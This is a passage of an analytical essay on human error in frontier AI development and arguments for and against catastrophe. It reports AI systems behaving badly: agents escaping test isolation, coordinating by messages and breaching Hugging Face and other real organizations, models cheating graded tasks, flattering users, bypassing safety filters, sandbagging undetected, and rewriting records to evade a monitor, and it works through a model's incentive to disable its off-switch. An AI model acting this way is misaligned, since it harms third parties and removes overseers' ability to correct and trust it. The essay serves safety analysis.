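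The labellers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying. After 60,000 judgements, the model was copying whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news. Yet the labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of posts. This result was so implausibly good that the researchers realized the labellers were not judging what they had hoped. They suspected that labellers could work faster by mainly looking for copied text. The code had worked as intended, but the researchers had wrongly believed that the labellers' choices measured quality. The mistake did little harm, and copying even had an advantage in accuracy. The researchers found 29 of 30 copied news summaries accurate, against 19 of 30 from a model trained on human examples.

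The slip came in another experiment, which was supposed to make a model continue a passage in a positive tone. Training pushed up the score

score = *r* − *βd*,

where *r* is the predicted human rating, *d* measures how far the model has drifted from natural language, and *β* sets how much drift matters. A change that was only meant to reorganize the code reversed the sign of the reward. By itself this would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty. The model therefore maximized −*r* − *βd*, which meant writing fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. Since the labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening.

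The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished, so they lost the run. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that any labeller could have stopped the training if the researchers had provided something like the cord that Toyota's assembly workers can pull to stop the line.

### Training tasks

Developers now train models on large collections of practice tasks, each with its own automatic scoring, so such errors can enter in many more places. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.

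The error that outsiders discussed most concerns the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Developers read this text to check whether a model is planning to misbehave. If the reward also depends on it, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. Anthropic therefore meant to keep the chain of thought away from the code that calculates rewards, but a technical error gave that code access to it in about 8 per cent of training episodes. These were mostly office work and other computer use, with some science tasks. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

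*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that this was at least the company's second independent error of this kind (CoT is the chain of thought). A previous one affected fewer than one in 10,000 samples, near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood's explanation, which it calls speculation, is that many groups were building tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them all.

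Redwood also thinks that reading 100 random samples would probably have exposed the larger error, provided the reader knew what to look for. If 8 per cent of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all sound is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. But the same inspection would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of exposing the smaller error, which Redwood thinks may still have affected behaviour because it came so late in training.

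OpenAI made the same mistake. It built an automated system to search its old training runs and found that models grading the answers had sometimes seen the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, such a grader scored about 1.5 per cent of the episodes. OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably slight. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, but gives a probability of perhaps 3 per cent that the affected models learned to leave misaligned goals, or something similarly worrying, out of their reasoning. The tests OpenAI described could have missed a small but important effect.

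Tasks can also reward the wrong thing. Before training, Anthropic checks its tasks for ways to score well by cheating. The check found many faults but missed others, and Mythos Preview trained on the tasks that still had them.

A fault can be too slight for any test to detect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit, which began with GPT-5.1, of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors, and attributes it to small incentives in training. Gizmodo reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after that model's launch, and that OpenAI did not find this very concerning. By March 2026 the habit was worse, and OpenAI found that it was especially common when users had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. The habit was harmless, but an unintended incentive had shaped several generations of models before anyone traced it.

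### Tests that reached real organizations

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could carry out cyberattacks. In a common exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The exercise is supposed to run without an internet connection.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs affected by a human mistake. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran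 it within about an hour. In the sixth, an unreleased model broke into a real company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

The earliest runs date from April, but nobody noticed until late July, when news of OpenAI's much larger incident prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 old runs. It found all three incidents within two days. The two victims it managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic says the incidents would have been less likely if it had carefully checked every route to the internet beforehand, monitored the tests live, or read the logs more thoroughly. Listing the off-limits systems in the instructions might also have been enough.

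Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That fairly describes how the incidents began, since Claude had orders to attack and false information about the target. It doesn't fully describe what followed, because Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real but never stopped for that reason.

Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

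### Reading the results and deciding to release

Someone must still interpret the test results correctly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released a model that flattered its users despite several warnings. In April 2025 OpenAI made several changes to GPT-4o so that it would take better account of what people liked, including adding a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. The new version praised people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

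The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although the company's written guidelines discouraged it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the figures and released the update.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI had carried out the update as intended, but on the mistaken belief that if people like a model's answers, the answers are good for them.

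Anthropic made a comparable misjudgement when it first let its own staff use Mythos Preview, and later said it had not been aware of the level of risk. The most worrying behaviour in that early period appeared during complicated internal work, not in the company's tests. Anthropic also misattributed a quotation from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in the model's *System Card* (2026), and removed it a day after publication.

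### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious case involves nearly every stage. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got past both restrictions, exchanged messages through an internal system, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios reports that they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems.

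No one at OpenAI told the agents to carry out the attack, and some refused to take part. The attack was therefore misalignment rather than human error, but people had made it more likely in several ways.

The agents' training had sometimes rewarded similar conduct. When the proper tools were missing or broken, agents learned to look for weaknesses in their environment. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score, because the task's designers had assumed that only honest work would pass.

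The test also gave agents no good reason to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that some exercises may have no known solution. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed in their messages. The agents with the most computing time for reasoning did most of the damage.

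No one was watching the tests closely enough, either. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read chains of thought on many training runs, but not on these tests. When it ran its current monitors over the records afterwards, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It had also left out the instructions and controls that come with its public products. In a later experiment, using the public version's set-up reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI left safeguards out because the tests were meant to show what the models could do without them, but that reason does not apply to a monitor that only watches.

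People also missed warnings. In late May one team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message system and others reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the service, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. The leaders of that response did not know what the other team's observations meant. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until three days later.

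It is reasonable to allow for hindsight, because staff on call deal with many alarms and the important one is easy to pick out later. The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI had tested the barrier. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. But people still chose to run very capable agents behind a barrier that might fail, with nobody reading the agents' reasoning.

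OpenAI paused some of its training and reported significant costs and delays to its research. In June the test went on because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. For the most severe alarms, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Counting errors

Engineers in other industries estimate the chance of such errors through human reliability analysis, which they developed largely for nuclear power stations. An analyst divides a job into steps and gives each one an error probability based on records, simulator studies or expert judgement. She adjusts these for conditions such as stress and poor instructions, then estimates how many errors someone would catch in time. In a standard handbook written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann put the chance of missing an item on a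 long checklist at about 0.003.

If each of *n* steps has an error chance of *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.003 and *n* = 500, the chance of at least one error is about 78 per cent, even though people get each step right 99.7 per cent of the time. If an independent check catches 90 per cent of errors, the chance of an uncaught error at any one step falls to 0.0003, and the chance of at least one in 500 steps falls to about 14 per cent.

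A check that catches 90 per cent of errors is realistic for some purposes. Swain and Guttmann assume that a person who checks routine work against written instructions misses about one error in ten. When Anthropic tested its automated monitor on examples of models cheating in training, the monitor also caught about 90 per cent of them. But nobody knows how many steps it takes to build a frontier model, and 500 may be far too few. With 5,000 steps and the same check, the chance that at least one error survives is back to 78 per cent.

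The formula can also overestimate the risk. Errors often come in clusters, for instance when a tired engineer makes three in an afternoon. The 500 steps produce 1.5 errors on average, and if these always came in threes, the chance of any error at all would be about 39 per cent instead of 78. Many errors also have no consequences, or are noticed because they crash a program.

The method works best for slips. A nurse who is wrong about the correct dose repeats the error with every patient until someone corrects her, so her errors can't be modeled as a 0.003 chance with each patient. Analysts can assign a probability to someone holding a false belief, but they have few records from which to estimate it, especially for a technology that changes every few months.

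### Why checks fail together

The fall from 78 to 14 per cent depends on the checks being independent. A check is independent if whatever caused the error doesn't also make the checker more likely to miss it. If two people have read the same incorrect manual, one checking the other's work is not an independent check, however carefully they work.

Swain and Guttmann's handbook corrects for a checker's dependence on the person she is checking. If she would normally miss a fraction *m* of errors but depends heavily on that person, she misses (1 + *m*)/2 instead. For *m* = 0.1, this is 55 per cent, which raises the chance of a surviving error in 500 steps from about 14 per cent to about 56 per cent.

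Adding checks helps less than one would expect. Suppose a fifth of all errors come from beliefs that everyone on the project shares, and no checker catches these. One check that catches 90 per cent of the rest leaves a 34 per cent chance that an error survives. A second such check lowers this only to 27 per cent, and further checks cannot lower it below 26 per cent. If both checks were fully independent, the chance would be 1.5 per cent.

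This happened with the GPT-4o update. Users' approval was part of the reward, and OpenAI also measured it when testing the new model on a small group. A model trained to please users will tend to pass a test of whether users are pleased, so passing was weak evidence that the reward was a good one. The expert testers were more independent because they relied on their own judgement of how a model should behave, and they did notice that something seemed wrong.

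AI developers face a similar problem when they use models to check other models. Anthropic relied extensively on Claude models to grade and monitor Mythos Preview, and models from the same family may share blind spots. To guard against this, its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves, and found few important errors that the models had missed. A check can also become weaker as a model learns what the check is designed to detect. When Anthropic let Mythos Preview see the monitor's reasoning and rewrite records of cheating up to 50 times, about 40 per cent of the examples that the monitor had reliably caught no longer scored high enough to raise a serious alarm. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically severe because it does not train its models against the monitor, but it could do so by accident, as happened with the chain of thought.

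Some checks rely less on what the builders believe. Redwood Research suggests altering the chain of thought in a random sample of training episodes, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the reward changes. If it does, the reward code has access to the chain of thought.

### Haste and competition

In the 1980s, the British engineer Jeremy Williams introduced another method of human reliability analysis. It multiplies the basic chance of error by up to 11 when people have too little time to find and correct their errors, and by up to 17 when a situation is important but unfamiliar. Both conditions are common in a race to build a new kind of machine. Even if haste only doubled *p* to 0.006, the chance of an error in 500 steps would rise from 78 to 95 per cent, and the chance that one survives an independent check would rise from 14 to 26 per cent.

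Competition can also lead companies to release models more often, which adds steps where something can go wrong, and it makes time spent on checking harder to justify. Redwood estimates that setting up a process to reliably find the faulty reward code would have taken a couple of person-weeks. That is very little for a large company, but a team with a deadline can always put off work that might find nothing.

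It is harder to show that haste caused any of the errors described here. OpenAI did not name it as a cause in its posts on GPT-4o and Hugging Face, and neither did Anthropic in its post on its tests, though companies have little reason to volunteer that they rushed. Haste seems most likely to have contributed to the GPT-4o decision, because OpenAI could have spent another week investigating its testers' doubts and lost little by it. Williams's multipliers come from other kinds of work, and nobody has measured them in an AI laboratory.

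Automation could raise or lower the error rate. Redwood expects errors to become more likely as companies hand development over to AI systems, which tend to do well on whatever someone might check and neglect the rest. But software is also good at the tedious inspection that people skip. An automated search found OpenAI's grading error after people had missed it in several models.

### How often mistakes happen

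Mistakes in building frontier models are common. At least three of Anthropic's models and several of OpenAI's were trained in ways that broke the company's own rule about the chain of thought. In one year, models from three leading developers attacked real organizations during tests. Given this record, a company building a frontier model will very likely make at least one error that it would have wanted to correct. The damage so far has been limited, but whether similar errors would be catastrophic in a much stronger system is a separate question.

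The record is not enough to calculate an error rate, because companies do not publish the number of steps or the number of errors that people caught and quietly corrected. A company that looks hard for mistakes and reports them honestly will also appear to make more of them than a company that does neither.

The record also includes only errors that someone found, often late and partly by luck. Anthropic's test incidents went unnoticed for months, until a problem at another company prompted a search. Redwood criticized Anthropic for exposing the chain of thought but praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding that mistake. OpenAI later discovered that it had made it too.

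Comparing two independent reviews of a project gives an estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first reviewer finds ten errors and the second finds eight, four of which the first also found. The second reviewer found four of the first one's ten, so she seems to find about 40 per cent of the errors. Her eight errors then suggest a total of about 20. The two reviewers found 14 between them, so about six remain.

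Anthropic has done something a little like this. A researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's models inside the company and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. None was as severe as those it already knew, so the company may already have found the worst ones. Shared wrong beliefs weaken the estimate, as they do any other check. If both reviewers hold one, neither will list the errors that follow from it, and the estimate will be too low.

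## When a mistake does harm and when it only breaks the machine

Most engineering mistakes produce something that does not work. A programmer who leaves out a bracket, for example, gets an error message. If mistakes in building a superintelligence only stopped it from working, they would waste money without causing a catastrophe, and it would matter little how many mistakes AI companies made.

But a broken machine is not a superintelligence, so any mistake in the first one must have left it able to think. Some mistakes leave that ability intact because they affect only the system's goal. A driver who enters the wrong address in a navigation system gets accurate directions to the wrong town. Similarly, OpenAI's double sign error in 2019 left the model fluent and changed only what it wrote about.

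### How a botched build can turn out

If a company tries to build a superintelligence to run the world's hospitals and makes a serious mistake that nobody catches, there are roughly five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Example | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to think well | It cannot draw up a workable rota | The company loses money and tries again |
| Weak and misaligned | It strikes patients off waiting lists | Some people suffer before staff stop it |
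| Capable and misaligned | It wants empty waiting lists and can prevent anyone from interfering | Catastrophe, possibly extinction |
| Near miss | It keeps everyone healthy, whatever they want for themselves | Anything from a mild loss to something worse than extinction |
| Good by luck | The company measured health badly, but the machine came to care about patients anyway | People benefit |

The claim about human error holds only if botched attempts usually produce a system that is capable and misaligned, or one that is nearly right but still disastrous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were weak in the sense that people could still stop them. A weak system can become capable without any change in its aims.

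Luck is a real possibility too, as when OpenAI's labellers mistakenly rewarded copying and got accurate news summaries.

### The argument for catastrophe

The argument begins with the idea that a very intelligent system could have almost any aim, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012. Working out how to get something is separate from deciding what to get. Samuel's checkers program, with one sign reversed, would have learned to lose as skilfully as it learned to win. The thesis is only that such minds are possible, and most of the serious disagreement is about how likely training is to produce them.

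The next step is that most aims are easier to achieve with more resources and without a shutdown. Writers on AI call these convergent instrumental goals, because systems with very different final aims would all have reason to pursue them. Suppose a machine has a job to finish, and there is a 10 per cent chance that people will switch it off first. It could try to disable the switch, which would use up 1 per cent of its chance of success. If the attempt works with probability *q*, and people switch the machine off when it fails, the machine's chance of finishing is

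- 0.90 if it leaves the switch alone, and
- 0.99 × *q* if it tries to disable the switch.

Resisting is better than cooperating whenever *q* is above about 0.91, whether the job is curing malaria or counting grains of sand. A weak machine with a *q* of 0.5 does better by cooperating, while a stronger one with a *q* of 0.95 does better by resisting, even if both have the same aim. The calculation assumes that the machine's only goal is to finish the job. If obeying people is also a goal, the machine may leave the switch alone however strong it is.

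Finally, testing may catch fewer faults in a machine's aims than in its ability. Developers notice ability faults because they produce wrong answers, and repair them because nobody will pay for those answers. A machine with a fault in its aims may answer every question well, either because no test exposes the fault or because the machine recognises that good behaviour serves its aims for now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system starts with 20 faults of each kind, and tests catch 95 per cent of the ability faults and 60 per cent of the aim faults. After repairs, the system works very well, but it still has one ability fault and eight aim faults.

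The danger depends on how likely each of the eight faults is to make a superintelligence try to seize control. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance, that chance falls to about 4 per cent.

The blog post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* sets out Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the argument before criticizing it. Developers train AI systems on tasks that are easy to grade, in situations where the systems cannot cause a disaster. A superintelligence will have options that never came up in training, such as replacing people with puppets that praise it, so developers will have had no chance to penalize choosing them.

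### Why the aims might be good enough

Present models learn both their abilities and how to behave largely from human writing. Some critics of Yudkowsky think this makes the orthogonality thesis much less worrying in practice. Training instils a tendency more easily when there are many examples of it, and human writing has far more examples of people helping one another and explaining why cruelty is wrong than of people devoting their lives to an arbitrary goal such as counting sand. On this view, developers are likely to produce only minds that resemble human ones, and will tend to get a model's aims and abilities either both right or both wrong.

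This is a good reason to expect a model to understand human values, but it could understand them without sharing them, as a con artist does with his victims' values. Human writing also includes many examples of tyrants. Reinforcement learning rewards results whether or not they follow a human example, so as developers rely on it more, the link to human data may weaken.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people invented contraception, so a mind can end up wanting something other than what its training favoured. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that most people still want children, and usually their own rather than those of a genetically superior donor. A deeper objection is that evolution could change only the genes that set up how a brain learns, not anyone's values directly, and early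 humans had no concept of genetic fitness to care about. Developers adjust the numbers in the model itself, and its training data describes what they want.

These replies seriously weaken the comparison. They also suggest a remedy, which is not to reward a model for bad conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to do that, but their published errors show that they sometimes rewarded bad conduct.

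The same critics think it is a mistake to treat alignment like computer security. A security defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks is poor, because attackers will concentrate on the remaining 1 per cent. But no attacker is searching for weak spots in a training method, so one that produces good aims 99 times in 100 might be nearly a complete solution. This argument seems right while developers are still shaping a system's aims, but it no longer holds once a capable misaligned system exists, because that system can search for weak spots in whatever people use to restrain it.

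Small errors in a machine's aims may also be tolerable. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a path on which developers first build a machine that follows instructions on research tasks that would take an expert a year. They then ask it to build a successor that they can trust with two-year tasks, and so on. On this path, they never have to build a machine that they could trust with absolute power. To check the successor, they could combine the judgements of many systems trusted with one-year tasks, or test it on questions whose answers they have withheld, such as asking it to forecast events that have already happened.

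Several commenters replied that this assumes most of what it needs to prove. One recalled an early experiment in which a simulated hand only appeared to hold a ball, and the human graders rewarded it because they couldn't tell the difference. Another pointed out that Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks. The post's author answered that people need to align only the first system in the chain, which need not be much smarter than they are, but conceded that even this system might scheme against them.

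The dispute is largely about whether errors in aims shrink or grow from one generation to the next. If each generation removes half the error it inherits, about a thousandth of the original error remains after ten generations. If each generation instead increases the error by a tenth, it grows to about 2.6 times its original size. A starting error that would be harmless in the first case could be disastrous in the second.

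Finally, a misaligned system won't necessarily want power. Training a system to do something well doesn't by itself make it want to do that thing at any cost. A model trained to predict text, for example, doesn't try to make the world's text more predictable. A superintelligence might also have a modest aim that it could achieve quickly. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take the danger very seriously but allow that a superintelligence might ignore people as people ignore ants. Its indifference could still harm people, just as a developer who drains a marsh to build houses kills the ants there without having anything against them.

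### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that a fault trained into a model's behavior on one task can spread to others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes. Afterwards the model sometimes gave violent advice or expressed a wish to take over the world when answering questions unrelated to programming, although nothing in the examples resembled these answers. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

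Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers was 20 per cent on eight questions the original researchers had picked for their interesting results, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. They repeated the experiment by training GPT-4o and 12 open models, with up to 671 billion adjustable numbers, on insecure code, and found the effect again in GPT-4o. For comparison, they trained a copy of each model on secure code. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, one of which asked what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about hunting the person down with a gun.

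Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both of two training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. That is a bad sign for stronger systems, although 13 models are too few to support a forecast about a superintelligence. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90 per cent of the new skill. Builders would already need a test for misalignment to know when to stop.

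Training a model on bad advice, like training it on insecure code, can make it misaligned on unrelated questions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and sport gave misaligned answers to such questions 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that after such training, models tended to answer more maliciously when a question was closer to the training examples. This suggests that the training doesn't simply switch on an evil character inside the model. Before any harmful training, the researchers measured how close 822 test questions were to the examples in the model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and later malice averaged −0.73. Changing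 the format of the examples while keeping their content reduced the effect by about half on average. Another AI model scored the malice, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ones.

If the pattern holds for stronger systems, builders could predict where a known fault will appear. In these experiments, the harmful effect weakened as situations became less like the training, whereas the argument for catastrophe assumes that systems are most dangerous in unfamiliar situations. But the effect of good training might weaken too, which Li and colleagues did not measure.

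Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, flattery and hostility to humanity. Copies trained on the same questions with harmless answers showed almost no effect, so the harmful answers caused it. The researchers ran each combination only once, and they consider the explanation for emergent misalignment unsettled.

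Which bad examples a model is trained on can matter as much as how many there are. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one 5 per cent subset of the harmful data led to misaligned answers up to 60 per cent of the time, while a different 5 per cent led to only 20 per cent. A developer who estimates the number of faulty examples from a random sample therefore still cannot tell how much damage they will do.

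Repair can be quick once someone knows about the problem. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a misaligned model returned to normal after about 40 corrective examples. But faults can pass from one model to another without anyone noticing. For *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. Even after they removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666, training another model on the rest could make it misaligned too. The effect seems to occur only when the two models start out nearly identical, as two versions from the same company might. This matters for any plan in which each AI system trains its successor.

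All these experiments support one part of the argument for catastrophe, which is that a model can behave much worse while remaining competent. They give less support to the claim that tests will miss the fault, because simple questions exposed it in most of the models. None of the models carried out a plan to gain power. If a little bad training can affect so much of a model's behavior, a little good training may too.

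### What developers report about their models' aims

Released models have far fewer faults than these deliberately damaged ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concluded that the company's models had no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, though they had limited misalignment in some contexts.

In July, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 5, describing the model's abilities and how it behaved in tests. Anthropic reported that the model, while working inside the company, sometimes tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to gain access to a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses that Anthropic monitored. At a million responses a day, that could still mean almost 100 attempts. Anthropic found that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no goal of its own.

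That is a small example of an instrumental goal. The model tries to get past a restriction because it prevents the model from finishing its work, and this can happen even if power is not one of its final goals. The result suggests that present training gives models broadly acceptable final goals but does not reliably limit how they pursue them.

Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5's misalignment as very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview, as thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* notes. It also rated Claude Sonnet 5's risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, quotes Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, but probably also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do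 more damage when it misbehaves. If it misbehaves half as often but does three times as much harm each time, the expected harm rises by half.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a similar improvement in GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to do badly on purpose without getting caught, it succeeded. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

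This makes the fall in flags harder to interpret. Suppose a model has 20 faults and its monitors catch 60 per cent of them, producing 12 flags. A newer model that also has 20 faults, but whose monitors catch only 30 per cent, would produce 6 flags and look twice as well aligned. Astra also took fewer harmful actions in realistic browsing and office tasks, where testers could check what it did, which is some evidence that its improvement is real. OpenAI adds that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade.

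The reports from both companies are reasonably good evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use, but they provide little evidence of how a system would behave if it could expect to win a conflict with people. In the off-switch calculation, a misaligned machine has good reason to cooperate until *q* reaches 0.91, and no released model has come close to those odds against humanity.

### Near misses

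Aims close to the right ones may be worse than aims that are far off. A machine whose aims had nothing to do with people might kill them for the resources they use, but it would have no reason to keep them alive and suffering. A machine with nearly the right aims might have such a reason. If the hospital company's machine aimed for survival but not for consent or happiness, it could keep everyone alive indefinitely in conditions they hated. Cappelen and colleagues mention that an AI could enslave and torture people for eternity, which would be worse than killing them.

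The extreme case is a system that knows exactly what people value and, through an error like the one in 2019, pursues the opposite. A system that had learned little about human values could not work against them so thoroughly.

Better alignment methods could make matters worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a good outcome is worth 100, extinction 0 and a terrible near miss −500. A crude project has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome and a 1 per cent chance of a terrible near miss, and otherwise ends in extinction. Its expected value is 10 − 5 = 5. A more skilful project has chances of 20 and 5 per cent, so its expected value is 20 − 25 = −5, although it is twice as likely to succeed. If a terrible near miss is worth only −200, the skilful project is better, with an expected value of 10 compared with 8 for the crude one.

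Nobody has the evidence to estimate these chances. Most near misses would probably be mild, such as a machine that nags people about their diets. A fully reversed aim should also be easier to detect than a subtle error, because the system would behave badly almost everywhere unless it was hiding its aims. The argument justifies special care over reversed signs and missing values such as consent, but it only weakly supports using crude methods. Those methods make a good outcome less likely, and their benefit depends on a guess about how often skilful builders would make the worst kind of near miss.

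### Whether safety work makes the first failure worse

Cappelen and colleagues have a different reason for thinking that safety work could backfire. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her to climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a probable death. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

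1. A serious AI failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument partly as a puzzle, and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to decide which premise is false. They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.

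The first premise is less secure than it looks. If the chance of failure stays at 10 per cent a year, a failure is certain in the long run. If it starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 19 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving, because it always relies on fallible people and devices, and each improvement is harder than the last. They compare it to hitting an ever smaller bullseye, whereas doing damage requires no such precision. They are probably right that the risk will never reach zero. But if it levelled off at 0.1 per cent a year, there would be a 50 per cent chance of going nearly 700 years without a failure.

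Another weakness is that a worse first failure does not always mean a worse outcome overall. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first successful attack will then be 15 times as deadly. They accept this, but reply that the example assumes the later attacks will happen regardless. If the village's destruction would lead the town to protect itself, saving the village could result in more deaths than it prevents.

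This is the most persuasive part of their case, because small failures do give warnings, as the Hugging Face incident did for OpenAI. A safety measure that only hides faults in weak systems would remove those warnings, and the faults would then appear in a stronger system. Training a model until it passes a particular test might do that. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning makes small failures easier to see, and a method that corrects a system's aims reduces the chance of failure at every level of power. The argument gives no good reason to withhold either.

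Cappelen and colleagues also make an exception for measures that both prevent a fall and soften it, such as handles fixed to the rock. In a footnote they add that if there is a limit to how bad a fall can be, the argument applies only until the climber reaches the height at which a fall could kill her. Above that height, chalk has no downside and may help her live longer. They say their argument might support policies such as a ban on some kinds of AI research, which would be like telling the climber to come down.

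## Whether a failed first build could be corrected

People usually correct a mistake after seeing its effects. With a superintelligence they might never get the chance, because a machine with bad aims and enough power could stop them from switching it off, retraining it or building another. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger from AI comes from this. His critics mostly agree that AI may reach a point where people can no longer correct their mistakes, but think people can learn a good deal beforehand about how to survive it.

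### The argument from a single attempt

Yudkowsky made the argument in 2022, as the third point of his list "AGI Ruin" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes it in full in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). Yudkowsky argues that at some level of ability, an AI with bad aims could kill everyone, for example by breaking into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. People can experiment and learn from their mistakes with AIs below that level, but a bad enough mistake above it would leave nobody alive to learn from it. The first system to reach that level must therefore already have acceptable aims.

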